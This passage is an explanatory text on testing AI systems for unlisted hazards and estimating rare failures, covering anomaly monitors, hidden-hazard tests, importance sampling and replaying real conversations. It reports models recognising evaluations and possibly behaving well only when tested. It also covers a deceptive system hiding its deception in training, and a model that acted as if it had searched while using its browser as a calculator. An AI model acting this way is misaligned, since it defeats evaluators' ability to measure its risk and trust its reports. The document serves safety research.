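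A filter can meet an average guarantee and still fail on a particular hazard. The first filter met its overall limit of 2 percent but accepted 15 percent of the dangerous actions that involved the block, because its latent retained no information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, it never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one. A monitor of prediction errors that uses the same latent would also miss this difference. The separate network retained information about the block because labeled accidents had involved it, but nothing in its training would make it retain the details of a hazard that nobody had labeled.

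### Asking whether an oddity matters

A language model can use general knowledge to judge whether an unusual scene is dangerous. Elhafsi and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, where they recreated the cases of a truck carrying traffic lights and billboards showing stop signs, and placed objects such as a boat or an elephant in the next lane. Twice a second, an object detector listed the objects in the camera image, and a language model assessed whether any of them could cause the car to make a mistake. They compared this method with a density detector and with SCOD, which estimates the object detector's uncertainty.

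| Detector | Stop sign on billboard | Traffic lights on truck | Strange object | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |

The language model did much better at finding these anomalies, partly because one alert at any time while the anomaly was in view counted as a success. The false alarm rate was per check, so a car making two checks a second would get about 26 false alarms a minute. Most of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes reported billboards that weren't there. With correct descriptions, the language model found every anomaly, and its false alarm rate fell to 8 percent.

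The language model couldn't tell when a description was wrong. It caught 9 percent of the object detector's mistakes, while SCOD caught 80 percent at a similar rate of false alarms. When an open shaft is described as a "clear corridor," the text contains no sign of the error, so the two kinds of detector work better together.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) combines a fast check for novelty with a slower judgment about danger. A small language model converts a description of a robot's surroundings into a vector, and a program finds the most similar vectors from the robot's past experience. If none is similar enough, a larger model decides whether the robot should continue or switch to a fallback, such as landing a drone in a field. With enough examples of normal operation, the small model recognized unfamiliar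 scenes better than GPT-4 did, because it could compare them with what that robot had seen before.

GPT-4 was better suited to the second step. In written scenarios about an air taxi, when it reasoned before answering, it called for a fallback in 89 percent of the dangerous anomalies and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Without reasoning, it called for one in only 65 percent of the dangerous anomalies.

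A drone may lose its chance to land safely while it waits for the larger model's answer. The planner keeps a path to each fallback open until the answer arrives, which usually makes the drone slow down. In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the landing place that the language model had chosen when it used this planner. It did so in 23 percent of flights with a planner that ignored the delay, and in 15 percent with one that started planning after the alarm. These figures don't measure whether the model chose the right place. The simulation also allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, while GPT-4 took about 19 seconds on average, including its reasoning, when the researchers timed it. At its average speed of 2.5 meters per second, the drone would fly about 4 meters in 1.5 seconds and about 47 meters in 19 seconds.

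Later systems have tried to shorten the wait. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) use a large model to identify possible failures and safe destinations during normal operation, so that the robot can quickly plan a route around unsafe areas after an alarm. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) describes a method for examining driving scenes in four layers: the street, infrastructure, movable objects and the environment. A small model trained this way found 90.8 percent of the anomalies, more than any of the large commercial models tested, and it can run without an internet connection. It judges single images, so it could miss a danger visible only in motion. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the same trade-off between speed and depth of reasoning in other robot monitors.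 Some return the robot to an earlier safe position when it gets stuck, without diagnosing the cause.

Using a language model to review novelty alarms can keep the delivery robot from stopping needlessly at every Christmas tree, but it can also cancel a useful alarm. Suppose the novelty check flags the unusual shine of the new floor sealant. The sealant's reaction with the robot's wheels wasn't in the language model's training data, so the model will probably classify the corridor as clean and freshly polished, and the robot will drive into vapor that it could have avoided by stopping at the first alarm.

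## How can anyone test for a catastrophe that is in no data?

Nobody can test directly for a catastrophe that is in no data, because testers can't stage or score an event they can't describe. The usual substitute is to leave a known hazard out of the training data and see whether the model penalizes it anyway. Testers can also measure how long a system runs without a catastrophe, or estimate the probability of a failure that is too rare to observe.

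### Hiding a hazard on purpose

For the delivery robot, a test with a hidden hazard could work as follows.

1. The testers choose a known hazard, such as the open elevator shaft, and remove every example of it from the training data.
2. They train the reward model and fix all its settings, including any alarm threshold.
3. They show it open shafts and count how often it scores driving in below every safe choice, including waiting.
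4. They show it harmless things that are just as unfamiliar, such as a Christmas tree, and count the false alarms.

Without the last step, a model that penalized everything new would get a perfect result. The testers also need two models for comparison, one with no safety training and one whose training included the shaft. Del Pinal and colleagues had both kinds of model when they withheld whole categories of harm from a chatbot's refusal training, so they could measure how much of the protection carried over to those categories.

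The hazard has to be missing from all the data that shaped the system, as it was in UNISafe's first car test. ReQueST's digit test did not meet this condition because the image generator had already been trained on the hidden digits.

The hidden hazard should also differ in kind from the hazards that remain. If the training data include falls down stairs and off loading docks, a fall down an elevator shaft is not a new kind of hazard. Testers can retrain the model several times, hiding a different kind of hazard each time. Suppose the model catches 95 percent of the hidden cases when they are falls, 90 percent when they are fires or collisions, 85 percent when they are electric shocks and 20 percent when they are poisonings. The average across the five kinds is 76 percent, but the worst result matters too, because an unknown hazard could resemble the poisonings.

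Finally, nobody should use the hidden hazard to tune the system. If designers try 20 worthless detectors on ten clips of the shaft, and each detector flags clips at random half the time, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one will flag eight or more. Wu and Hilton (2024) guarded against this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* by settling their methods on four kinds of input before testing them on four others.

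### Why pretraining spoils the test

It is almost impossible to remove every mention of a hazard from a language model's pretraining text. If researchers deleted every page containing the words "elevator shaft", the text would still include building codes in other languages and news reports about people who fell four floors. If a million documents mention the hazard in some form and a filter removes 99.9 percent of them, 1,000 remain.

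Even a perfect filter would leave the model enough information to infer the danger, because the training data would still include the facts that elevators move between floors and that long falls kill people. Removing those facts too would produce a model lacking so much basic knowledge that its failure would reveal little about ordinary models. People outside the company that trained a model also usually can't check its training data.

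Testers can keep a catastrophe out of the training data of a small model trained from scratch, but such a model lacks the general knowledge that makes language models promising. Testers could also invent a hazard, such as purple tiles that destroy the robot in a game. No text describes these tiles, but nothing about purple suggests danger, so only a model that avoids all new colors would pass.

A fairer test would use a real hazard that people discover after the model's training ends. If the first accident report about the floor sealant appeared next month, testers could try today's models on it. Such hazards are rare, though, and each soon stops being a fair test because later models will have been trained on the report.

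### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robot completes n deliveries without a catastrophe. If the deliveries are independent and each carries the same risk p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the risk at which that chance would be only 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

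p ≈ 3/n

| Deliveries without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the risk | Catastrophes per million deliveries at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day would need 164 years to make three million, and a fleet of 100 such robots would need about 20 months. A single catastrophe during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Retraining the reward model restarts the count, because the new model may behave differently.

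The bound covers hazards that nobody has listed, which a test with a hidden hazard can't do. But those hazards have to occur during the test, and someone has to notice the harm. If the sealant's vapor made people ill weeks later, the testers might still record every delivery as safe.

The bound also holds only for the conditions tested. If the elevator doors are open during one delivery in 10,000, and the robot always drives into the shaft when they are, it still has a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 deliveries without a fall. The 0.3 percent bound would be correct, since the true risk is 0.01 percent, but it would no longer apply if a mechanic left the doors open for a week.

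Testers can learn much more about this hazard by staging it. If the robot passes open doors safely 300 times, they can be 95 percent confident that its risk of falling when the doors are open is at most 1 percent. If the doors are open during one delivery in 10,000, that means at most one fall per million deliveries. Establishing the same limit through ordinary work would take three million deliveries without a fall. However, testers can only stage hazards that someone has thought of, and the 300 trials have to vary, because repeated passes by the same doors in the same light may add little evidence.

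AI systems may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from every type of standard evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. If a system is careful only during tests, passing them doesn't show that its risk in real use is low.

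### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose one delivery in a million is dangerous, and a detector does as well on whole deliveries as UNISafe did in its first car test, catching 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagging 7 percent of the safe ones. Over a million deliveries, it would raise on average 0.95 correct alarms and about 70,000 false ones. At one minute per alarm, a person would need nearly 1,200 hours to check them all.

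The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common the danger is.

| Dangerous deliveries | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.14% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0014% |

In the last case, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 7 percent to about one in a million for half the alarms to be correct. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate would take about three million safe deliveries with no false alarms.

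A second detector can help. If it has the same error rates, makes independent mistakes and checks every alarm from the first, about 4,900 false alarms remain and the pair still catches 90 percent of the dangers. But detectors trained on the same data tend to share mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without first finding an input that causes one. It considers adversarial training insufficient because users will try inputs that the testers never considered, and some will search for harmful ones with more resources than the testers had. An intelligent system might also deliberately behave well when it suspects that it is in training. And when catastrophic inputs are extremely rare, testers may not be able to search long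 enough to find even one.

ARC asks how likely the testers' search is to produce a catastrophic input, even if it hasn't produced one yet. In one example, a detector flags an AI system's engineering plan as catastrophic if 20 specific internal measurements in the detector are all too large at once. If each measurement is too large for one input in 100 and all 20 vary independently, the probability of a flag is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. But if a common cause raises all 20 together, the probability could be as high as one in 100.

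One version of the method describes the possible inputs with a bell curve, then calculates the bell curve that best fits the activity in each layer in turn, up to the output. ARC considers this approach fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the layers are related. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the next layer recalculates it and checks that the two answers match. They always do, but the method treats them as two separate coin tosses and estimates a 50 percent chance of a match.

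The method also needs a detector that can recognize a catastrophe. ARC suggests using a weaker, trusted AI system, with extra time and the ability to question the stronger one. If the weaker system can't recognize some kind of harm, the estimate will leave that harm out. False alarms can also outnumber the rare occasions when a deceptive system reveals its deception in training, and the estimate then can't be used to tell a deceptive system from a harmless one.

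Wu and Hilton tested two approaches to estimating how often small language models, with one to four layers, would output a particular token (a word or part of a word). The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Searching for inputs that produced the token worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both worked better than ordinary sampling. One extrapolation method splits the activity for each input into a part that favors the token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs, so a thousand inputs provide a million combinations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the two parts may not be independent, which can bias the estimate.

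The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports better results for simple, untrained networks, whose connections are still random. The method calculates a network's average behavior from its connections without running it. Using about as much computation as running the network on N samples, it sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than one in N with less than 30 percent error. Ordinary sampling is almost useless for events that rare. The method currently depends on the connections being random, but ARC hopes to extend it to trained networks. Developers could then train a model to avoid a rare disaster that never occurred during its training.

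### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling is a way to measure a rare failure by altering the model so that it fails more often. If the original model gives answer y with probability p(y) and the altered model gives it with probability q(y), then

estimated failure rate = average over the altered model's answers of [p(y) / q(y)] × failure

where failure is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in a million tries and the altered model gives it once in ten. About 50 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful, and each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. Dividing the total by 500 gives an estimate of one in a million.

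Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples with this technique than with ordinary sampling. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also showed that a single safe answer is weak evidence that a model will always answer that request safely. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

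Small changes in a request's wording also affect the chance of a harmful answer. Rewording one request raised another model's estimated chance from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings and a reliable way to judge harm.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the altered model to produce the event more often while staying close to the original. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two fairly small language models. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. In the smaller model, 95 percent of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

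Someone still has to define the failure and choose a signal that guides the training toward it. Suppose the delivery robot falls through open elevator doors once in ten million deliveries and through a maintenance hatch nine times in ten million. If the altered robot falls only through the doors, the estimate will be a tenth of the true rate. Repeating the calculation may give the same wrong answer each time, so the estimate could look reliable.

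Researchers who can't alter a model can search for a rare failure in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, kept the prompts that produced the most extreme answers, varied them and repeated the process. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behavior with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but the researchers tested it only on overlong and repetitive answers. They also warn that the probabilities apply to their artificial prompts, not to real use. The method requires a failure that comes in degrees, so it wouldn't work for the porcelain cup.

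### From a small test to a large deployment

A model that passes a test of 1,000 questions may have to answer billions after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even if it hadn't produced one yet. They found that the highest probability among n questions tends to follow the formula

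−log(highest probability) = A / n^k

They estimated A and k from the ten riskiest test questions. Suppose the highest probability is one in 10^6 among 100 questions and one in 10^4 among 1,000 questions. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions.

| Number of questions | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
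|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. For forecasts from 900 to 90,000 questions, the figure was 86 percent. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

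Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, but a model could give the same information in many other words. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer. Using 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests, they reliably predicted the worst risks among the rest.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many questions as they tested, and assumed that later questions would resemble the test questions. Attackers may change their questions after seeing how a model responds, and people may find new uses for it. The total risk is also larger than the risk from the riskiest question, because small risks add up. If a model answers a million questions and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

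### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues try to keep test questions realistic by reusing real ones. They take conversations with an earlier model, remove its last answer, let the new model answer instead, and count how often it misbehaves. GPT-5.2 labeled the resulting transcripts as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations.

The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before examining the actual rates, and also made retrospective predictions for two earlier models. Across all three models, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. Its worst prediction was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for a misbehavior that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000.

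This misbehavior, called calculator hacking, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Nobody had been tracking it, but Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging evidence that a test can find a failure nobody listed, though it comes from one fairly common behavior that the researchers already knew about when they checked.

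A catastrophe would probably be much rarer. If it occurs once in 10 million conversations, it has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Old conversations may also fail to reveal risks from abilities that only the new model has. Similarly, a replay of the delivery robot's trips from last year would not include a floor sealant that the building's owner applied this morning.
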